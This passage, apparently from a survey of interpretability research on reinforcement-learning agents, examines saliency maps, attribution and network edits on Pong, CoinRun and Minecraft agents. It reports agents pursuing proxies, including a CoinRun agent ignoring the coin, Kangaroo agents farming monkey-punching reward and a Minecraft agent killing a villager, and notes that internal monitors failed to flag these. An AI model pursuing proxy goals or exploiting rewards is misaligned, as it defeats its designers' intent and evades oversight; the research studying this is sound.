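One possible reply is that these were poor maps and that better ones would support better explanations. Puri and colleagues had objected that the blur score adds up changes to every action, including those the agent was never going to take. Their own method, called SARFA, scores a part of the screen by its effect on the chosen action. It first measures how far the probability of that action falls when the part is removed or blurred:

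$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, $s$ the original screen and $s'$ the altered one. The method then checks whether the alteration also reshuffled the other actions. It sets the chosen action aside, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and measures how much they differ before and after with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when nothing has changed. The final score combines the two:

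$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is high only when both are high. For the Pong agent with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for up, still and down, a blur that changes the logits to 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5 cuts the probability of moving up from 78.6% to 45.0%, so $\Delta p$ is 0.336. The relative odds of the other two actions stay the same, so $K$ is 1 and the SARFA score is about 0.50. A blur that makes moving up more likely has a negative $\Delta p$, so the blurred region does not count as a reason for the move, although the older blur score could be the same as for the first blur. If a blur raises all three logits by 1, SARFA correctly gives it a score of zero.

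Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than earlier methods did. This is evidence that SARFA's maps look right to experts, but it is the wrong test for an agent that may be playing for the wrong reasons, because an accurate map of such an agent should look wrong to them. Puri and colleagues' only evidence for Atari is sample pictures from three games, in which SARFA highlights smaller areas than the earlier methods do.

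### Five methods, four games

Huber and colleagues tested the maps against the agent instead of against human judgement. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, took 1,000 screens from each game, and compared five methods. Besides SARFA and the blur maps, these were:

- occlusion, which covers one square patch at a time with a plain colour;
- RISE, which hides many random combinations of areas and averages the results;
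- LIME, which cuts the screen into segments of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

They first checked whether the maps depended on what the agent had learned. This check, called parameter randomisation, replaces the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and makes a new map after each replacement. If the map still looks like the original after the weights have been replaced, it didn't depend on what the agent had learned. Occlusion, RISE and SARFA passed. The blur maps depended only weakly on the output layer. LIME looked suspicious on one of three similarity measures, but this is probably harmless, because its segments have the same edges whatever the agent has learned and that measure is sensitive to edges.

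Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the agent in some way. To check whether the map ranks pixels correctly, researchers use input degradation, in which they remove the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the agent's output changes. Huber and colleagues reversed this procedure. They began with a black or noisy screen and restored 84 pixels at a time, a little over 1% of the screen, starting with those the map ranks highest. The sooner the agent's output recovers, the larger the area under its curve and the better the map.

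They scored each map on two outputs, the agent's estimate of future reward and how much better it rated its chosen action than the alternatives. Higher scores are better. The results for Ms. Pac-Man show how much the scores depend on these choices.

| Map | Reward estimate, from black | Choice of action, from black | Reward estimate, from noise | Choice of action, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
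| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

When the test started from black, occlusion was best at finding the pixels that influenced the reward estimate, and SARFA was best at finding those that influenced the choice of action. A random map beat both methods on both outputs when the test started from noise. The scores also varied widely from screen to screen, and occlusion's score of 3.08 had a standard deviation of 3.2.

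This is largely because a map does well when it hides pixels in a similar way to the test. Occlusion and SARFA had covered parts of the image in black. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey and SARFA to a blur, both did well when the test started from noise but dropped to about the level of a random map when it started from black. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME led there on most measures. These results came after a search through 4,918 combinations of settings for the ones that would do best on this same test.

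SARFA's lead on the choice of action is the best evidence that Puri and colleagues improved on the blur maps, though there is a small doubt about it. Huber and colleagues' appendix defines $K$ as the divergence itself, which would raise the score for the reshuffling that the original formula penalises. This may be only a slip in the write-up.

More focused maps can also leave things out. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the game's score, while maps from the other four methods regularly did. If SARFA had been the only method used on Amidar, its maps might not have marked the score, and nobody would have thought to change it.

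### The opponent's paddle in Pong

By 2024, some researchers were building agents whose decisions a person could read, instead of trying to improve the maps. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns from reward to choose actions using these numbers. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons that a person can follow.

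On an example screen from Pong, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers explained this odd result by examining how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames in which the agent facing this opponent moved at random, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle's position is therefore a very good guide to where the ball is. It may even be more reliable than the image of the ball, because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

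Next, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. A player who watches the ball doesn't need to see the opponent. But both the SCoBots and ordinary agents trained on pixels fell to the level of an agent that moves at random. The pixel-trained agents' saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles.

The researchers also repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play against the invisible opponent too, and giving up the cue did not lower their average score in normal play. That score, the agent's points minus the opponent's, was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before.

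Hiding a paddle might disrupt an agent's play for other reasons, so a second kind of change is useful. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) edited the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only when the ball is on its way back. Everything remains visible, but while the ball approaches the agent, the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues later tested agents trained with six different algorithms on this version.

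| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly. The changed game is not inherently harder. In the HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents' scores dropped from 16.0 to −12.6, but agents trained on the new version from the start reached 18.1. A few unskilled human players scored about the same in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2). IMPALA's small drop shows that training for reward does not necessarily make an agent depend on the paddle, even when it can. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's robustness but test none of them.

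These scores can't distinguish an agent that competently follows the wrong paddle from one that is merely confused, because both lose. Recording whether the agent moves to the height of the motionless paddle would separate the two.

The same caution applies to the many other games that Blüml and colleagues altered without inspecting anything first. In Boxing, they turned the agent's character red, and agents that had scored between 77 and 99 fell to between −7 and −1, most likely because they no longer recognised their own character. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, which should make it easier for the mother kangaroo to reach her child, but agents that had scored thousands of points then scored almost none. They had earned their points by punching monkeys, which the game rewards more than the rescue, so the fault lay in the reward. Changing the game can reveal that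 something is wrong, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the cause is a proxy, a faulty reward or incompetence.

In Pong, the decision tree supplied the missing cause and led the researchers to predict that hiding the opponent would ruin the agent's play, which it did. This prediction was closer to a warning than anything the saliency maps of Pong produced. But the tree belonged to a different agent, which received a list of objects rather than pixels. The researchers guessed that the pixel agents had learned the same strategy, and they could confirm this only by altering the game.

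Delfosse and colleagues call the problem "previously unknown", which is too strong. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised it after training Pong agents against two opponents. Agents facing an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached the winning 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. An agent facing an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached had not scored more than 15 points after 10,000 rounds. The paper suggested that agents facing the constant tracker were using its paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position, and judged them unfit to play against people. It based this suspicion on a comparison of training results, about two years before Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by examining a decision tree.

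## The CoinRun agent that ran right and ignored the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published a close study of a CoinRun agent's network and reported a feature they labelled "coin". Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin and watched their own agent run past it. The earlier study is therefore a good example of what people learn from careful inspection when they do not yet know about a failure.

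### The game and the first agent

A program generates every CoinRun level. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the difficulty influences the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The agent starts at the left end, and the coin lies at the right end, next to a wall. The space between them contains buzzsaws, moving enemies, boxes and lava pits. The coin is the only reward. The level ends when the agent takes the coin, touches a hazard or uses up 1,000 steps.

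The agent sees a 64-by-64 colour image centred on itself. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the original version of the game paints two small squares in the top left corner. Their shades give the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

Hilton and colleagues trained a network on this version for about 2 billion steps. The network had no memory and computed both the policy and the critic's value from the current image. The trained agent failed about one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic in effect estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If success is certain, a coin 50 steps away is worth 0.95 and one 20 steps away is worth 0.98.

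### Sorting a layer into features

The network had five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third, which has 32 channels, because they found the others much harder to read. They used integrated gradients to divide the critic's value among the activations in that layer:

$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

Here $A(x)$ is the layer's activations on image $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value. The baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, is a layer of zeros. The attributions add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, the network's value for this image minus its value when the whole layer is zero. If those two values were 0.96 and 0.90, the attributions would total 0.06, with perhaps +0.08 from a coin and −0.02 from a buzzsaw.

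This gives a separate number for every channel at every position, which is too many to look at. To reduce them, the researchers collected attributions from a few thousand images in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates such a table with a few patterns, each a fixed mixture of channels. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows. Most of the resulting patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel.

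They named each pattern by looking up the image patches that activated it most strongly and identifying what the patches had in common. On one example screen, four patterns responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Other labels were less tidy, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The finished tool coloured each feature differently and laid the attributions over a recording of the game, so viewers could see what raised or lowered the value at each step.

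The analysis identified a coin feature, and coins usually had positive attribution. A more detailed visualisation showed that the feature also responded to something other than coins. The researchers found the image that activated the feature most strongly at each position on the screen. In the top left corner, the feature responded strongly to a white speed square, which shows that the agent is running right at full speed. In the left half of the screen, it mostly responded weakly, because coins never appeared there.

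### Failures, phantom coins and edited weights

Hilton and colleagues used the tool to examine a few of the agent's rare failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and briefly hid it. The agent, which had no memory of the buzzsaw, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it meant to land on dropped out of view. The researchers picked these cases by hand, and all of them are failures of competence, since the agent did not survive.

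They also searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from what the critic predicted, and found two "hallucinations". In one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Being 30 steps closer to the coin would raise the value by about the same amount. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

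The strongest test of the labels was to edit the network. If $v$ is the pattern of channels for a feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf{T}}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Hilton and colleagues built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Because most patterns were close to a single channel, this nearly amounted to disconnecting that channel. They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted how often each hazard ended a level.

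| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. Deaths from buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold in the first edited network, while deaths from enemies did not rise. The second edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent needed to react.

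The edit made the network only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it died on them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network did. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit on more features achieved at most about half of full blindness without damaging the agent's other abilities.

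These experiments are much better evidence than most of the saliency claims about Atari agents, because they show that the policy uses the hazard features to stay alive. Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin. If they had removed the coin feature and the agent had still finished its levels as reliably as before, that would have been a reason to doubt that it needed to see the coin. It would not have shown what the agent's goal was, because an agent whose goal was the coin might also run right until it bumped into one.

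### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the layer they could interpret best located objects, and that the level generator also varied the layout of objects most. They proposed that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. A network that sees only a few layouts can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general buzzsaw detector. They are less sure that varied training is enough to produce interpretable features, because a feature must also be useful for the task if the network is to learn it.

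To test the idea, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages of their published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
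| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

With 100 training levels, the critic's value climbed smoothly through the game, as if the network had memorised how long each level took, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The broad trend is clear, but the individual scores are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and they stopped evaluating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

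The kind of variety in the training levels matters. A generator can produce 100,000 different arrangements of boxes and buzzsaws and still put the coin beside the last wall every time. If the hypothesis is right, training on these levels strongly encourages a network to learn what a buzzsaw looks like but does little to make it distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The "new levels" in the table also had the coin at the end, so an agent could complete 99% of them while ignoring it.

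### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable spot. In a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its score has to be compared with what luck would give. In their paper *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. With that many levels, the gap is too large to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent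 did better because it is better at staying alive and not getting stuck. In one recording, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a cleaner comparison, because the agent's skills stay the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication that used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. The agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often. It may have been drawn to the coin, but far too weakly to call the coin its goal.

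When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often in testing, and randomizing more levels reduced this further. One commenter read an early version of their graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to produce agents that could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where they had never seen one.

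### The critic and the policy want different things

Hilton and colleagues' tool mainly explained the critic's value, but the policy chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic and the policy had learned the same proxy. They first compared the critic's values on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

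The researchers also made gradient maps of the critic's value. The end wall was at least as bright as the coin, and buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value, which makes little sense if the colours are taken at face value. The researchers therefore considered only the size of the effects, not their direction. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but they could not rule out some role for the coin from the maps alone. The comparison with and without coins was much more informative because it changed the object itself.

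Next they changed the end wall so that the agent could run through it. The critic had learned to value the wall, and it gave its highest values just before it, where the coin would have been in training. The agent went through the wall and kept running right all 114 times that it reached it. If the policy had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped just before the wall or turned back, so the policy had instead learned to go right.

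The critic guides the policy's training, and the two agreed in every training level because running right always led to the wall. But even a perfect reading of the critic would have given the wrong prediction about the agent's behavior at the permeable wall. This also means that fixing the critic might not fix the agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

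### Detecting coins and seeking them

In an earlier, informal write-up, the same team tested Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with moved coins. That network also ignored the coin, except when it happened to run into it. This result matters because the two studies had trained rather different agents.

| | Hilton and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the game | Original, with speed squares | Later version, without them |
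| Training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |
| Levels | New ones throughout | 100,000 |
| Network | Five convolutional layers, no shortcuts between layers | Deeper, with shortcuts between layers |

Both teams used the same training algorithm, PPO, and neither network had a memory. Hilton and colleagues deliberately simplified their network, which helped gather the object features in one layer, so a standard network would probably have been harder to interpret. Still, the network with the labelled coin feature also ran past the coin. The test changed more than the coin's position. Hilton pointed out in a forum comment that the levels with moved coins came from the later version of the game, so they also lacked the speed squares. But the network evidently played well enough to reach the end of these levels, and the missing squares are not an obvious reason for it to ignore the coin.

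The coin label was therefore compatible with an agent that did not seek coins. A feature can respond to coins because they help the critic predict that a level is nearly over, even if the policy does not use that feature. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, and offered this to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end becomes visible. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 points for the wall, which is closest to what Langosco and colleagues later found in their own critic.

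| Points for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks output the right value in training. Attribution could in principle tell them apart, but only if the coin feature responds to the coin itself rather than its usual surroundings. The phantom coin was a hint that surroundings might matter, since the yellow-brown shape was next to a wall.

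The team also applied Hilton and colleagues' method to levels with moved coins. According to their informal write-up, the coins generally no longer had any positive attribution. No feature picked out coins regardless of context, although several had coins among their strongest examples, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

Hilton's comment explains why the examples are hard to interpret. The method displays only the patches that activate a feature most, so a small response to coins can determine which patches appear. Suppose a feature's activation is 1.0 for a platform alone and 1.2 for a platform with a coin. Even if only one platform in a hundred has a coin, every top example will show a coin, and a researcher might well label the feature "coin" although most of its response comes from the platform. Hilton thought something similar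 had happened with his own "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature. All its examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms without them.

He raised two further problems. First, the team had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions, so a coin feature might still have been there but too weak for the method to select. Second, even if the coin's attribution really had dropped, the cause was unclear. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, so that the network no longer detected it properly, or the network might still detect the coin but make less use of that information in its later layers.

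*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the later layers. In levels where the coin had been moved, an agent trained on ordinary levels could ask an expert agent for its next move. When the agent asked whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain, it rarely asked on meeting a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. An anomaly detector that monitored the second-to-last layer did no better than asking at random, and the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

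Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the altered levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's second-to-last layer asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges instead. They infer that the layer does not represent the coin at all. That inference is slightly too strong, because the helper might have failed to use coin information that was there. A linear probe trained to find the coin would be a more direct test. Still, their result is consistent with a network that detects coins in its middle layers and discards most of that information before it chooses an action.

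The coin was in an obviously strange place, but nothing the researchers monitored inside the agent gave reliable warning of this before the agent made its mistake.

### Why a map can't highlight "right"

Attribution and saliency maps show how an output depends on the image, but a preference for running right may depend on it only slightly. In the simplest case, the policy gives "right" a logit of 4 whatever is on the screen. Blurring any patch leaves the logit at 4, so the saliency map is blank. Integrated gradients gives the same result, because its attributions must add up to the logit on this image minus the logit with the layer set to zero, and 4 minus 4 is 0. The whole preference is in the baseline, so the method assigns none of it to any object.

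Other parts of the map would still be bright. If a buzzsaw raises the jump logit from 1 to 5, the map will correctly highlight the buzzsaw. An agent that pursues the coin also jumps over buzzsaws, so its map could look the same for most of a level. The two agents would differ most clearly when a coin was in view and getting it required something other than running right, but no training level contained such a moment.

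A real policy is unlikely to have a perfectly constant preference, and in the original version of the game the speed squares show when the agent is moving right. But a policy might use those squares, which show the agent's current motion, only to time its jumps. The critic's proxy was easier to find because a wall is an object on the screen, and the gradient maps highlighted it. The policy's proxy was a direction, which Langosco and colleagues identified by letting the agent run through the wall.

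## A Minecraft agent that mistook a villager for a tree

The CoinRun agents had no memory and only one object to reach. VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an agent that plays Minecraft. Players of the game gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in a three-dimensional world that is newly generated each time. VPT sees the same picture as a human player and acts through the keyboard and mouse. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined VPT's network. They also discovered that the agent would punch a villager to death if the villager stood where a tree trunk should be. They found this behaviour without inspecting the network, but later inspected it to try to explain the behaviour.

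### From human videos to a diamond pickaxe

An agent makes almost no progress in Minecraft by trial and error alone. To collect one log, a player has to hold down the attack button for about three seconds, or 60 steps of the game. A policy that pressed it at random half the time would succeed once in $2^{60}$ attempts. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) therefore began with imitation. They paid people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that predicts from video alone which keys a player is pressing. It predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a network, the foundation model, to imitate the players.

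The foundation model chopped trees and made crafting tables without receiving a reward. It also hunted animals and killed zombies, so it was attacking living things before reinforcement learning began.

Jucys and colleagues studied a version with 250 million parameters, trained to make a diamond pickaxe through more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning. The code repository for OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) offers three versions trained this way. One started from the foundation model, one from a copy trained further on house-building, and one from a copy trained further on the first minutes of play. Jucys and colleagues do not say which one they used. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reinforcement learning from the foundation model failed to teach even the steps needed before making a pickaxe. The agent they studied makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes,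 so it probably started from one of the other two.

This agent is very consistent at first. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. It finds diamonds in 20% of episodes and finishes the diamond pickaxe in 2%.

### Six seconds of memory

VPT's convolutional layers turn each frame into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then combines these lists across time. It has four layers with 16 attention heads each. At frame $t$, a head gives every frame $s$ in its memory a weight and adds up what it has extracted from them:

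$$w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_u \exp(q_t \cdot k_u)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s w_{ts}\, v_s$$

The head computes the query $q_t$ from the current frame, and the key $k_s$ and value $v_s$ from frame $s$. The weights add up to 1, so a head that gives a weight of 0.9 to a frame from two seconds ago outputs mostly what it extracted from that frame.

The agent's memory holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but making a diamond pickaxe takes it 3 to 10 minutes. To find out how it keeps to its task, Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights of all 64 heads over the first 1,000 frames of an episode. The heads always attended to the last three or four frames, and also to certain key frames further back, such as the moment a block of dirt broke or the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. The researchers speculate that the recent frames show what has just happened, while the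 key frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached.

A key frame leaves the memory after 6.4 seconds, so it can't by itself keep track of the agent's progress through a ten-minute task. Much of that progress is visible on the screen. If the row of items at the bottom contains a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next job is to find iron. However, the agent still played well when the researchers put items in unusual slots, or in a part of the inventory that only shows when a menu is open, so they think it also uses its memory. When they erased the memory before every frame, the agent barely reached a tree, chopped a single log and crafted nothing. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but erasing only the key frames would better test what they contribute.

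The researchers changed what the agent saw, which helped to distinguish attention patterns that arose from the network itself from those that were responses to the game. One head attended to every fourth frame even when they showed it the same frame 1,000 times, so nothing on the screen can have caused that pattern. When they inserted a single image of the inventory, another head attended mainly to that image for most of the time it stayed in memory. After the image had left the 128-frame window, the action probabilities still differed by around 0.1%, because the network's stored state held traces of it.

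### Switching off one output at a time

Attention weights do not show whether a head affects the agent's actions. In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues found a head in the first layer that affected the logits for attacking, but removing its contribution hardly changed the agent's performance.

For a more precise answer, Jucys and colleagues tested the 128 outputs of each head individually, 8,192 in all. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent ran to the villager, punched him for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped some logs. For every frame, they set each output to zero in turn and noted how the probability of attacking changed. Removing a single output made a meaningful difference only when that probability wasn't already close to 0% or 100%.

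They concluded that uncertain actions are easier to influence. But near 0% and 100%, even a substantial change in the logits hardly moves a probability. They tried to rule this out by repeating the comparison with the logarithm of the probability, which gave almost the same result. That check only works near 0%. Suppose that switching off an output always lowers the log odds of attacking, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by exactly 1:

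| Probability of attacking before | After | Change in probability (percentage points) | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The effect on the network is the same in every row, but both measures make it look negligible at 99.99%. Comparing log odds would have avoided this problem. The experiment also removed only one output at a time, so it would miss any information that several outputs share. It didn't identify the part of the network that made the agent punch the villager.

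### A villager under the leaves

The idea for the villager scene came from general knowledge that vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features. Jucys and colleagues do not say that an attention pattern or saliency map suggested it. They first looked for villagers already standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but they ran away and it stopped attacking.

The researchers then built a tree with a villager in place of its trunk, with leaves and logs overhead and four invisible barriers to keep him in place. VPT went for this "villager-tree" most of the time. It killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes. The researchers do not report how many episodes they used to calculate that figure.

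It also reports about 100 runs of a different scene, in which two villagers stood under leaves at equal distances to the agent's left and right. The agent went to each side roughly half the time. In several runs it ignored both villagers and ran to some trees further away, and once it turned round and left. These runs show how often villagers under leaves attracted the agent, but they don't show how often it killed them.

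Repeated trials are important because VPT's choices are partly random. In another test, the researchers gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went to look for trees. Someone who ran only that trial might have concluded that VPT can't craft until it has chopped something. But the agent didn't do this again for more than 500 episodes, and in most of those it crafted with the logs and carried on.

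The researchers tried blocking every attack to which the network gave a probability below 99%. In a preliminary test, the agent then left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck because the rule also blocked the harmless digging it needed to do to get through grass. When VPT stands right in front of a real tree, its attack probability is often above 99.99%, so the network was apparently less confident about the villager, and its action probabilities gave some warning of the mistake.

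Jucys and colleagues say the mistake depends on the villager's brown clothes, the green leaves and the fact that he stands still, but they report varying only whether he stands still. They do not report testing a villager dressed in another colour, an empty gap under the leaves, or a penned villager in the open, which would show whether the leaves matter. If VPT also punched the empty gap, it might simply be walking up to leaves and attacking at the height where a trunk should be, rather than mistaking the villager for anything. The logs overhead also gave a wood-gathering agent a good reason to go there.

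### Mistaken identity or the wrong goal

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent pursues a proxy, something like "an upright brown thing under leaves", whether or not it is wood. It could also be a perceptual error, in which the agent is pursuing wood and the network mistakes the villager for a trunk. The agent would rarely behave differently under these two explanations during training. Minecraft's endless new worlds provide the variety that Hilton and colleagues thought readable features depend on, but few of them would put a villager where a trunk should be.

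The distinction between the two explanations isn't sharp. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that some image classification mistakes, such as judging a skin lesion malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph, can count as goal misgeneralisation. They also retrained the maze agents that had preferred a yellow gem to a red line, using a simpler maze and more than 1,000 agents in total. A network receives yellow as a combination of red and green. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents took the gem and others the line, probably depending on whether they had learned to detect the original yellow line through the red channel or the green one. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly due to how each agent detected its target.

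VPT's behavior after punching the villager suggests that it was still pursuing wood, which is consistent with its having mistaken the villager for a tree. In the 300-frame recording, it looked up and chopped the real logs. In another run, it opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, and the inventory was empty. It is harder to interpret why VPT kept punching the villager. A real log breaks off after about three seconds and a villager never yields one, but VPT remembers only 6.4 seconds and may be bad at noticing that no log has appeared.

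The evidence from inside the network also supports a perceptual error, but only weakly. On gradient saliency maps, distant trees were brighter at the leaves than at the trunk, which fits an agent that finds trees by their foliage. When a real tree and a villager-tree were both in view, the real tree was slightly brighter. Starting with these maps could have given the researchers the idea of replacing the trunk, but they used the maps to check hypotheses they already had.

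The researchers also compressed the channels of the fifth convolutional layer into a three-colour picture of the villager-tree. The picture had no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, which they took as a sign that the network did not separate them well. But three colours can't show everything in the layer, so the compression may have discarded the distinction. A similar picture of a villager in the open would have helped to check this.

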